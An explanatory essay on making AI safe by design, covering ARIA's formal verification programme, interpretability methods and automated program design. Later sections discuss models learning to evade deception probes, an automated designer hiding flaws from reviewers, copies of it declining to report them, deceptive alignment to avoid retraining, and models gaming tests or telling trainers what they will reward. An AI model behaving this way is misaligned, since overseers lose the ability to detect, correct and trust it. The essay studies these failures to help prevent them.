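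Engineers can also check safety while the system is in use. In one design Dalrymple describes, a fast verifier checks before each action that a simple backup controller could very likely still return the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the previous check has already established that it can probably recover. The argument works by induction, like the proof that insertion sort works, and doesn't depend on how the main controller chose its action.

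Neither method requires people to understand the main network. Dalrymple and colleagues say a guarantee is valid if the verifier can establish it, however developers produced the AI. They also think a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable AI, since the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. But chess is unusual in this respect. A doctor's rule for prescribing a drug, for example, can fit on a page, while a model of everything the drug does in the body can't.

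### The plan of 2024

Dalrymple called his proposed system a gatekeeper. To build it, developers would retrain copies of frontier models, the most capable general models available, for different jobs. Some copies would help experts write the world model and specification as a series of small changes, which people would review like changes to software. Another copy would search for proofs. Another would become the controller, and developers would retrain it, and perhaps shrink it, until they could prove that it met the specification. Whenever the verifier found a situation in which the controller failed, developers could add it to the controller's training.

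This plan put most of its structure around the AI, in the world model, the specification and the proof checker. It also put some inside the AI, because developers would train the controller to be easy to verify as well as good at its job.

Dalrymple proposed that people design a language for combining many kinds of mathematical model, which AI systems and experts would then use to describe each application. He quoted "The Bitter Lesson" in support of this approach, which he wanted to be more flexible than Cyc's attempt to write down the contents of the world. He also limited the first applications to subjects that scientists already understood and could predict. A suitable problem would be hard because it had many parts, like a power grid, rather than because nobody knew how the parts worked.

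Each of the programme's three technical areas was meant to address a reason for doubting the approach. The first would build tools for writing specifications, since sceptics said nobody could formally define safety in the real world. The second would do the specialised machine learning, to test the claim that training an AI to meet such a specification could never be economically competitive. It would try to produce a controller that had a proven safety bound and outperformed controllers without one. The third would put a system into real use, because sceptics expected companies to choose ordinary AI anyway.

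Dalrymple also hoped the gatekeeper would make an international agreement possible. In his simplified model, countries and companies could agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and none would gain by breaking the agreement. For this to work, the guaranteed systems would have to make the world safe from rogue AI in less than about 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5 percent of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

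By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In June, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals (2025) invited applications for the machine learning work. ARIA planned to give £18 million to one organisation, which had to be a UK nonprofit with first-rate security and at least £3.6 million of outside funding. It envisioned a secure facility that would contain frontier AI and use it to produce narrower systems with guarantees. It also asked applicants to predict how much of the progress they planned would be made by general AI without them.

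### Objections from Mars landers and biology

Critics had already questioned whether proofs could cover the physical world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that a proof applies to a system of symbols and never to the world itself. His example is Perseverance, the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure, but they proved nothing about the landing or about what would happen if a transistor in the computer broke. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate only from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

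Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. The model can also include its own uncertainty. This reply is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't fully answer Dickson, because even if the proof is certain, someone still has to estimate how likely its assumptions are to hold, and the final risk estimate is no more certain than that.

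Dickson's second example is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argues that to prove a new virus could not hurt anyone, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need to know the body's starting state. Google scientists have mapped about a millionth of one human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the work needed for such proofs to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

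One reader of Dickson's essay objected that he had picked a much harder task than the one Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, so the proof would be mostly about software and no one would need to simulate a body. The reader is right about that proposal, but the machine would still make a dangerous sequence that wasn't on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest something more ambitious, an AI that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection applies fully to that proposal.

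They also argue that good world models must be possible, because the AI systems people fear most would have to predict the world well to carry out complicated plans reliably. If an AI can have an accurate model, they say, people can build one too. However, the AI's model might consist of weights that nobody can audit. Also, an attacker only needs to predict that one plan will work, while a guarantee must cover every plan the AI might choose.

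People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could list things a person might do, without saying how likely each one is, and that the verifier could then check that the system is safe in every case. This might work for a car that has to avoid pedestrians, since there are limits on how fast a person can run. It is less promising for a chatbot, whose readers might believe anything or be looking for ways to hurt someone. A verifier that had to allow for all of them might reject almost every useful answer.

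### Writing the specification

Even a perfect world model would be useless without an adequate definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to write a complete specification for a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Developers could use something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but a capable AI might then find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm. They could also train a neural network to learn a definition from human judgements, but many definitions usually fit the same judgements, and the learned one may be as hard to read as any other network.

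They suggest several ways to make the problem easier. Engineers can specify the behaviour of a whole system even when they can't specify its parts. For example, nobody can define exactly which pixels show a pedestrian, but a collision is much easier to define. A specification can also be stricter than necessary, so that it rules out some safe actions along with the dangerous ones. And AI can help by criticising a draft or finding cases where two drafts conflict.

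These suggestions are most useful for narrow systems such as cars, where people largely agree on what counts as an accident. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective. But a mistake in a specification can be more misleading when a proof comes with it, because people may stop looking for failures that the proof appears to rule out.

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that their machine matches the one in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. If the machine were a distant server running a chatbot, the buyer couldn't inspect it. He expects guarantees about physical systems to require continuous inspections, which leading AI companies are unlikely to accept. This would be a serious problem for an international agreement, because rivals would have to trust proofs about one another's systems.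 Ammann treats it as an open research problem.

### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had stopped looking for an organisation to do the specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general models would soon gain "by default" many of the abilities the new team was supposed to develop. When he told his colleagues he would probably select nobody, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop.

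ARIA then dropped its plans for a second round of projects on physical systems such as supply chains, but let existing projects finish. It had wanted the projects to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than as a general chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the plan assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and rapid progress had proved this wrong. ARIA decided to concentrate on cybersecurity, where it saw the most urgent need.

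Ammann's new thesis followed in May 2026. She moved the £18 million to the programme's tools, explaining that frontier AI had progressed unexpectedly fast and that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient. A verified firewall, for example, protects whoever installs it, whereas a gatekeeper agreement could fail if one powerful developer refused to join.

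The new tools are mainly for general AI agents, which can work through long tasks without help. Existing proof software is designed for a few people working on text files. Ammann wants a shared database in which many agents can try different proofs at once and store a new result only if a checker accepts it. People would spend their time on the specifications and assumptions, because the checker can't verify that those are right.

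### What the change says about competitiveness

Under ARIA's first plan, a specialist team would train AI systems that were easier to verify. General models improved so quickly that Dalrymple no longer thought the team was worth funding. General models also overtook AlphaGeometry, a specialized system for solving geometry problems.

A proof checker doesn't have to compete with general models in this way, because engineers can use a better model to find proofs and keep the same checker. Progress in AI then makes the structured part of the system more useful, much as faster computers made alpha-beta pruning more useful. ARIA states this principle, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI," in a 2026 *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals.

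Dalrymple hopes AI companies will also use the tools in training. A model that learns to write code by passing tests may learn to cheat on them, but a proof has to cover every possible input. As in mathematics, the model could still exploit a badly written specification.

ARIA cancelled the work that was supposed to test whether AI trained to meet a safety specification could outperform ordinary AI, so the programme has not answered that question. Checking the output takes resources, and a competitor can skip it. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but calls it "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety", partly because companies that used only such tools would fall behind those with general AI. A speaker in *Provably Safe AI* would solve this with a law banning artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as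 the law bans the sale of drugs without them.

### Software that comes with a proof

Software is the best place to try the new approach, because a program is already a system of symbols. Programmers often rely on subtle rules about how the parts of a program fit together. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes how, in most languages, these rules are written in comments at best and tend to get lost as the team grows. In a language like Lean, programmers can state such rules formally and have the computer enforce them.

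Before AI could help, proving software correct usually took too much work. The developers of seL4, the small core of an operating system, needed about 27 person-years to verify 9,300 lines of code, or about one person-year for every 340 lines. CompCert, a verified compiler for the programming language C, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. But in HACMS, an American military research programme, systems protected in this way, including a helicopter with people on board, withstood determined attacks by professional testers.

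In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, language models had to write programs with proofs for 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, but on only 44 percent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27 percent in Lean.

A larger success came in early 2026. A general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved a central property of the result. Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, says in *Lean* (March 2026) that nobody had expected this to be possible yet. Ten agents did the work on their own, according to kirancodes.me. De Moura's May 2026 talk, also called *Lean*, gives the exact theorem, which in simplified form is

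decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and all data smaller than one gibibyte, or about 1.07 billion bytes.

Two programs that left the data unchanged would satisfy this theorem, so it doesn't establish that the new library makes files smaller. It also doesn't cover what happens when an attacker sends the decompressor a damaged file that the compressor never produced. The AI's version did pass the test suite, which gives some evidence on points the theorem leaves out.

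Someone then used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to look for bugs by running the library on unusual inputs. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that 105 million runs turned up two bugs, both outside the verified code. This is good evidence for the proof, but it also shows that bugs can remain in the parts the proof doesn't cover.

A harder project still needed ideas from people. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that manage digital assets. The borrow checker rejects programs that use data in unsafe ways. Sergey and Claude produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, according to the Lean project (2026). If that estimate is right, the work went about four times faster, but nobody also did the project without AI to check.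 Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, while Sergey had to come up with the new proof strategies.

Unverified software is also getting cheaper. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for less than $20,000. It could compile the Linux operating system, but nobody had proved it correct. A company that wants a compiler quickly has a reason to skip the proof. Verified software will become normal only if proofs add little to the cost or customers insist on them.

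ARIA is now funding a larger test, with £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects that include work on Android devices and on software that contains AI agents. Under its plan, teams spend six weeks building and verifying something, and independent attackers then spend a week trying to break it. The plan includes attackers because a specification can be incomplete and an assumption can fail in use. ARIA acknowledges that only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that verified software and hardware could prevent. Most of the rest comes from methods such as tricking an employee into revealing a password.

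Verified software also doesn't make the agent that wrote it safe. The checker examines only what the agent submits, so the agent could write a flawless firewall and still do harm elsewhere on the network. The agent may also have helped write the specification, since Ammann wants AI to draft specifications and point out hidden assumptions to the people who review them. She therefore lists two questions the programme has yet to answer: how much its success depends on aligned, reliable agents, and whether it can assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

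## Redesigning trained networks, and design done by AI

The proof checker at the centre of ARIA's programme doesn't make the model that writes the proofs any less opaque. Some researchers want to analyse the trained network and turn it into something people can understand. Others would leave the network opaque and have it write readable programs to do the work in its place.

### From a trained network to a Python program

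For very small networks, a computer can do the whole translation. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called MIPS, which trains a network on a task and then rewrites the network as a short Python program. Each task turns one or two lists of numbers into a new list. In one task, the network adds two binary numbers, reading one pair of digits at a time from right to left.

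1. MIPS trains recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers called a hidden state from one input to the next. It tries larger and larger networks until one gets every test example right, then looks for a smaller one that also does.
2. It simplifies the weights. Many settings of the weights produce exactly the same behaviour, and training ends at an arbitrary one. MIPS converts the network to an equivalent form with simpler weights and rounds any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.
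3. It collects the hidden states from many examples. In the adder, 10,000 of them fall into four tight clusters, just enough to store two yes-or-no values. These are the latest digit of the answer and the carry. A table can now describe the whole network by giving the next state for each state and pair of digits.
4. It looks for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table. The new digit is 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the carry are 1. The new carry is 1 if at least two of them are.

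This is the method children learn at school, but in binary. When a task involves larger whole numbers, the hidden states form a regular grid instead. If a network stores four numbers as 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can decode them as 1, 2, 4 and 5.

The second step, simplification, can turn a Python program that a person would not understand into one they would. One network had learned to add up the last five numbers it had seen. Without simplification, the extracted program had variables that started at values such as 198 and 483 and affected one another for no obvious reason. With it, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them.

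MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when given examples and asked to write a program. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so together they solved 43. The score measures only how well MIPS translates trained networks into programs, because the team had dropped every task that its networks couldn't learn perfectly. Some translations failed because noise in the network put a few wrong entries in the table. Others failed because the network had used continuously varying quantities instead of separate states.

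Michaud and colleagues then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the extracted adder works for any binary numbers, including those it was never tested on. The proof gives an algorithm found by gradient descent the kind of guarantee that insertion sort has and that Flint's programmer could not get from a trained sorting network.

Doing the same for a large network will be hard. MIPS tries every possible way of matching clusters to combinations of values. There are 24 ways for two yes-or-no values, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. A better method could avoid this exhaustive search, but nobody knows whether a language model's abilities correspond to any short program.

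### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made networks easier to interpret by changing how they train them. They trained small transformers on Python code with gradient descent, but after each step they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. This helps because a unit that connects to only a few others is less able to combine unrelated functions.

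The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do the task while every other unit stayed fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Switching off the circuit and leaving everything else running severely damaged performance, which is good evidence that the network was using it.

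The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. An early layer detects the opening quotation mark and records which kind it is. A later attention step finds that mark and copies its kind to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as a simple one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same error. Soares proposed that researchers who understood networks should be able to predict strange failures before seeing them. Gao and colleagues did this on a very small scale.

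Sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues expect improvements but still think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The white-box transformer lost much less capability, but its designers could not explain individual behaviours in the same detail.

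The explanations also take a lot of work. The team chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which took about a day each. At that rate, one person would need about four years to explain a thousand equally simple behaviours. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes an automated method that explains single weights. It could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones.

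Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using a sparse network to explain an ordinary one. They trained a sparse network alongside it, with small translators between corresponding layers. When they changed the sparse network's record of the quotation mark and translated that change, the ordinary network became much more likely to write the other kind of mark. A second test had a weaker effect. They suggest building such a counterpart only for the behaviour that matters most, such as deception. This would save a lot of computation, but the team would need to know in advance which situations trigger that behaviour.

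### Choosing what a network learns

Setting weights to zero restricts a network's form but not what it learns from its examples. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes controlling what it learns too. Goodfire's business is interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, with little ability to steer in between. Goodfire's alternative, which it calls intentional design, is to see what the model would learn from each example and decide which parts it should learn.

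A model trained on arithmetic problems solved in the style of a pirate will get better at arithmetic and also start to talk like a pirate. Interpretability tools can split the planned change to the weights into labelled parts, such as arithmetic, pirate speech and encouraging language. Developers could then keep the arithmetic part and leave out the rest. Eventually a language model with written principles might make this choice for every example. Goodfire believes the method respects Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" because nobody would write the network's contents by hand.

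The main worry is that the network will learn to evade the tools. A probe is a small detector that uses a network's internal numbers to identify, for example, whether the network is making up a fact. If developers penalise the network whenever the probe goes off, gradient descent can reduce the penalty by making the network more truthful, but it can reduce it just as far by changing how the network represents made-up facts so that the probe no longer detects them.

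A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 20 of 100 models are deceptive and a probe detects 18 of them, with no false alarms. Developers who use the probe only as a final test will discard those 18 and keep 82 models, of which two, or about 2.4 percent, are deceptive. If they instead train the 18 until the probe no longer flags them, and nine of them learn to hide their deception instead of becoming honest, all 100 models will pass the probe but 11 will be deceptive.

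Goodfire agrees that simple versions fail in this way. Blocking the part of the change labelled as pirate speech also fails, because the network learns it another way. The company therefore avoids working directly against gradient descent. To reduce made-up facts, it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model while reinforcement learning changed the original. Training could then affect the internal numbers that the probe reads only by changing the text the original writes. Goodfire reports that this worked through billions of tokens of training and that the probe could still detect made-up facts in the trained model.

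Those are the company's own results. Made-up facts are also a favourable case, because researchers can test whether the probe still works by looking up whether a claim is true. They have no such reference for testing a probe meant to detect a hidden goal.

Training on interpretability signals could also spoil their value as an independent test of the finished model. Goodfire suggests using fast methods in training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for the test. This would help if the methods had different weaknesses. But Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade several. It describes all the proposed solutions as hypothetical and wants extensive testing before anyone uses them on a frontier model.

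A researcher at the Alignment Research Center describes a more ambitious plan. The center wants to detect structure in the weights as training adds it, use that structure instead of tests to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is low enough. If a model does something terrible once in ten million uses, a million tests have about a 90 percent chance of missing it.

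ARC has a theoretical reason to start during training. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble any program so that no efficient method could learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. In the worst case, a finished network might be just as unreadable. ARC can already estimate the average output of some simple networks with random weights using less compute than sampling would. But it doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding and using the structure that training creates. Its estimates would also have to remain accurate when a network is trained against them, as Goodfire's probes must.

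### Flint and Christiano on automated design

All these methods add work to search, and sparse training makes the result far less competitive. Flint preferred to speed up design by automating it. He pointed out to Christiano that people had designed aeroplanes, railways and microwave ovens without an end-to-end search. Christiano agreed that this was a good reason for hope, but answered that search was far outperforming design in AI. There was also no history of competitive AI designs to learn from.

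Christiano's main reason for optimism about design was that AI systems might do the designing. The pace of human thought would then no longer limit design, and both design and search could use large amounts of computing power. He thought it completely unclear whether design would then outcompete search, and he kept working on making search safe because he expected dangerous search to play some part anyway. He would have switched to design if search had begun to look hopeless. Flint accepted that Christiano's work would be useful because it would produce either a safe way to search or evidence that there was none.

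Language models can now write programs well enough to test the idea.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves a program by repeatedly rewriting and testing it. The user provides a first version, which can be very crude, and a function that automatically scores any new version (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). AlphaEvolve shows a language model some earlier programs from its database, along with their scores, and the model proposes changes to the code. AlphaEvolve then runs the new program through easy tests, followed by harder ones, and stores it with its score.

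The team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 percent of them and improved on it in about 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49.

Google also uses AlphaEvolve's programs in its own operations. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports a 0.7 percent gain in efficiency at the company's data centres. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system is now a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. It also cut unnecessary data writes in one of Google's main databases by 20 percent.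 These figures come from Google, which is likely to publicise its successes.

This is decent evidence for Christiano's hope. AlphaEvolve uses computing power to write readable programs, and it works better with stronger language models, so progress in training those models also makes it a better designer. It needs thousands of proposals and can work on hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch, an earlier Google system, needed millions to write functions of 10 to 20 lines. The method doesn't depend on Google's software, since an open system described in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

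But AlphaEvolve does not do design in Flint's full sense. It is better described as a search over programs guided by a very knowledgeable language model. It keeps a population of programs and varies the better ones, a process that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to natural selection. Nothing in this process requires each part of a program to have a simple and accurate explanation. Unless users have another language model grade programs for simplicity, AlphaEvolve will favor a tangled program with a slightly higher score over a clear one. The result is at least a program, so people can read it, test it and sometimes prove things about it.

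AlphaEvolve often works on code that trains other networks. It sped up the training of the language model it runs on. It also improved a network that solves power grid problems, raising the share for which the network found workable solutions from 14 to more than 88 percent. People can read the improved training code, but it still produces weights that they can't read.

### Heuristics for planning

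A planning program looks for a series of actions, such as moves that rearrange stacks of blocks, that leads from a starting situation to a goal. It decides which situation to explore next by using a heuristic, a rule that estimates how far each situation is from the goal. Experts can write an excellent heuristic for one kind of problem, but this takes a lot of work. General heuristics can be used on every kind of problem but don't work as well.

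In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write a heuristic for each of eight kinds of problem. They gave the model a description of the problem, two examples, and heuristics for two other kinds of problem. They asked for 25 versions, ran each on 99 practice tasks and kept the best. They then tested it on 90 new tasks, most of them much larger. In the block problem, for example, the practice tasks had at most 29 blocks and the test tasks had up to 488.

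| Planner | Heuristic | Tasks solved (of 720) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple planner in Python | None | 120 |
| Simple planner in Python | Standard general heuristic | 243 |
| Simple planner in Python | Written by DeepSeek R1 | 373 |
| Fast planner in C++ | Best of six general heuristics | 324 |
| Fast planner in C++ | Learned separately for each kind of problem | 371 |

The experiments cost about $7 in total in language model fees. DeepSeek R1's heuristics performed best overall, even though the Python planner is much slower than the C++ one. But on a problem about painting floor tiles, they solved only four tasks, while the standard heuristic solved ten.

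The heuristics are short enough to check by hand. The heuristic for stacks adds 1 for every block in the wrong place, plus 2 for each block on top of it. A misplaced block under three others therefore adds 7. A person can see that this is sensible and that it will sometimes overestimate the work, because clearing one stack may fix several blocks at once.

The planner builds every plan from permitted actions and returns one only if it reaches the goal, so a bad heuristic can slow the search or keep it from finishing in time, but it can't produce an invalid plan. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes a similar system for problems with numerical quantities, and that system often matched the best specialised planners. Deduction engines similarly protected AlphaGeometry from its network's bad guesses.

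Twenty-five versions is a very small search. In a preliminary experiment with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, most of the improvement came from the first five versions. Most of the skill evidently came from the language model's training, before any scoring began.

### Can people trust a designer they don't understand?

The AI systems in these examples were trained by gradient descent, and nobody can fully explain why they propose one program rather than another. This matters little when the result can be tested exactly. Anyone can multiply out the 48-step method and confirm that it gives the right answer. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calls one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs counterintuitive, but engineers don't need to know how AlphaEvolve arrived at it to check that it computes the same function as the old circuit.

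Most design work has no such test. AlphaEvolve works only where a computer can score the result, which rules out problems that need experiments by hand. The score can also be wrong. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state but that AlphaEvolve needed to produce valid solutions. These experts could recognise a bad solution when they saw one, but they might not if the design were more complicated or the designer were better at exploiting gaps in the score.

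People could read the design instead. A few hundred lines from AlphaEvolve might take an afternoon. A careful reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour and works 2,000 hours a year would need about three months to read the 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks, and five years to read a system of two million lines. A large team could divide the work, but each member would see only a small part of the system, and some faults arise from how the parts interact.

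Reading a random sample of the code is faster, and it works well for finding repeated mistakes. If the designer makes the same mistake in 50 separate places, reviewers who read a tenth of the code have a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one instance. They have a 10 percent chance of finding a dangerous flaw that appears in only one place. An honest but careless designer will probably leave many mistakes of both kinds, but a designer trying to get something past the reviewers would need only one such flaw.

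Flint's abstraction layers offer a better way to read a large system. Suppose each 500 lines come with a one-page explanation. Two million lines would then need 4,000 pages, still too many for most people. But if each layer could summarise every ten pages of the layer below in one page, a reader could start with the top four pages and go into detail only where something seemed important or odd. Human engineers manage large systems in much the same way.

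This works only if the designer writes accurate explanations. Christiano had raised the difficulty of ensuring this, and Flint illustrates it with a network that predicts the positions of the planets in a world where no one has discovered Newton's laws. Its trainers can check the predictions against observations. If they also reward it for explaining the motion, they can judge only whether the explanation is short and plausible, because they don't know the true laws. They may end up with a network that is good at writing plausible explanations. The trainers of an automated designer would face the same difficulty if they rewarded it for explanations that satisfied reviewers.

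A proof checker can close part of this gap, because reviewers can rely on a proven statement of what a piece of code does without reading the code. The size of the code matters less as designers describe more of the system with such statements. The remaining explanations, such as why a medical program should give one symptom more weight than another, still need a reader who understands the subject.

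Another AI model could read all two million lines in far less time than a person, but a copy of the designer would miss many of the same flaws. If the designer had a reason to hide a flaw, the copy might have the same reason not to report it.

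## Which safety problems remain under search and under design

Training could accidentally give an automated designer a reason to hide flaws from its reviewers. Gradient descent keeps whatever scores well, and a network can score well while pursuing a goal that nobody chose. If people wrote the learning algorithm and understood every line of it, they would remove some of this danger, but less than one might expect. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, studies a hypothetical system of that kind, which he calls brain-like AGI. Comparing it with a frontier language model helps show which problems come from search and which would remain without it.

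### How training can produce a goal nobody chose

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose from its goal. A bottle cap has a purpose, because someone designed it to keep water in a bottle, but it has no goal. A system has a goal in their sense only if, while running, it searches for plans or outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent searches over a network's weights in the same way. If it finds a network that itself searches over plans, one optimizer has produced another, whose objective no programmer wrote. Training selected that objective only because it led to good scores on the training tasks.

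Developers might train an agent to find the door in a maze, and all the doors in training might happen to be red. An agent that heads for red things would then score as well as one that heads for doors. If the developers later put the agent in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it might walk skilfully to the furniture. This would be inner misalignment, because the reward was right but the agent learned a different goal that fitted the same experience.

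More data doesn't always help. Suppose a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and an agent is rewarded when the lamp lights up. The timing shows that the reward is for the light. But an agent that likes pressing buttons and an agent that likes light will both press the button as often as they can, so training that selects on behaviour can't separate them.

A network doesn't have to contain a planner at all. It could learn a large collection of habits instead, and Hubinger and colleagues ask when training would favour a planner. In their simple model, the training procedure has P units of optimization to spend, and the task comes in N varieties that each need different behaviour. The procedure can spend f(x) units on building a planner that contributes x units of its own to whatever variety it meets, and share out the rest. Each variety then gets

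(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and a planner that contributes 20 units to each variety of task takes 600 units to build. With ten varieties, each gets 100 units without the planner and only 60 with it, so habits are better. With 100 varieties, each gets 10 without the planner and 24 with it. The two approaches are equal at 30 varieties. Real tasks overlap, so what a system learns on one carries over to others, and the planner's advantage is smaller than in this example. Still, few systems are given as wide a variety of tasks as a frontier language model.

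Several other conditions make search more likely to produce a planner. A broad model class is more likely to contain one, and memory gives a network more room to run it. A preference for simple solutions also favors planners, because a general method for solving mazes has a shorter description than a long list of turns. Hubinger and colleagues add that a system which predicts people has to represent how people pursue goals, and might reuse that representation to pursue goals itself. This condition fits language models well, because they learn mostly from human writing.

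Developers could penalise long computations to discourage run-time search, but the penalty might push any goal that did emerge further from the real objective, because pursuing a convenient stand-in takes less computation than working out what serves that objective. For example, people evolved a dislike of pain, which is much quicker to act on than a concern for spreading their genes. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later.

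The worst case is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. A network with the wrong goal might represent its own training well enough to behave as its trainers want in order to avoid being changed. It would have no reason to keep behaving that way once the threat of being changed had passed. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) thought it plausible that tools for inspecting networks would catch a simple stand-in goal, but unlikely that they would catch a network that was actively trying to fool them.

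Hubinger and colleagues suggest writing the search by hand and having the network supply only the objective, much as AlphaZero combines a hand-written tree search with learned evaluations. Learning a second search inside the weights would then improve performance less. Developers could also train the objective directly by comparing its predictions with the rewards that followed, which would penalise a wrong prediction even if it happened to produce good behaviour. But the network could still predict wrongly in unfamiliar cases. For example, if all the doors in training are red, a network that predicts high reward for red things rather than for doors can still make perfect predictions during training.

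### Answers that nobody can check

A network with no goals of its own could still fail to tell people what they need to know. Christiano calls information inaccessible if trainers can't check it and can't expect a network that has learned to report checkable things to report it correctly too. For example, trainers can compare a network's predictions of what Alice will say next with what she says. To predict well, the network may need a detailed representation of what she is thinking, but its training does not reward it for describing her thoughts.

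The trainers could ask it what Alice is thinking, but as with Flint's network that explains the motion of the planets, they could reward only answers that seem plausible. Two very different networks would do well:

- One translates its representation of Alice's thoughts into words.
- The other works out which answer the trainers will reward, and gives that.

A network that translates its internal numbers into words and one that predicts what its trainers would say agree when the trainers know the right answer, so more questions with known answers don't separate them. They differ when the trainers would find something else more believable than the truth. Christiano worries that training may find the second network more easily, because it can already predict what people will say and only has to apply that ability to its trainers, while the first needs new machinery for the translation.

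However, the honest network might need less computation, because the second network has to compute what is true and then what to say. Christiano doubts that developers can rely on this, because a general preference for less computation would also make networks less capable. He calls his argument informal and thinks there is a reasonable chance that someone will find a solution through one of its gaps.

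The problem also affects competitiveness. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves some easily checked number. It would use up everything it didn't measure, including customer goodwill and code quality. People who could ask their AI systems only for checkable facts would run their affairs in much the same way, while an AI system with a simpler goal could use everything it had learned. To get what they want, people need to know how well things are really going, but a dangerous system needs only some long-term goal that its own knowledge can serve.

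### Experiments on language models

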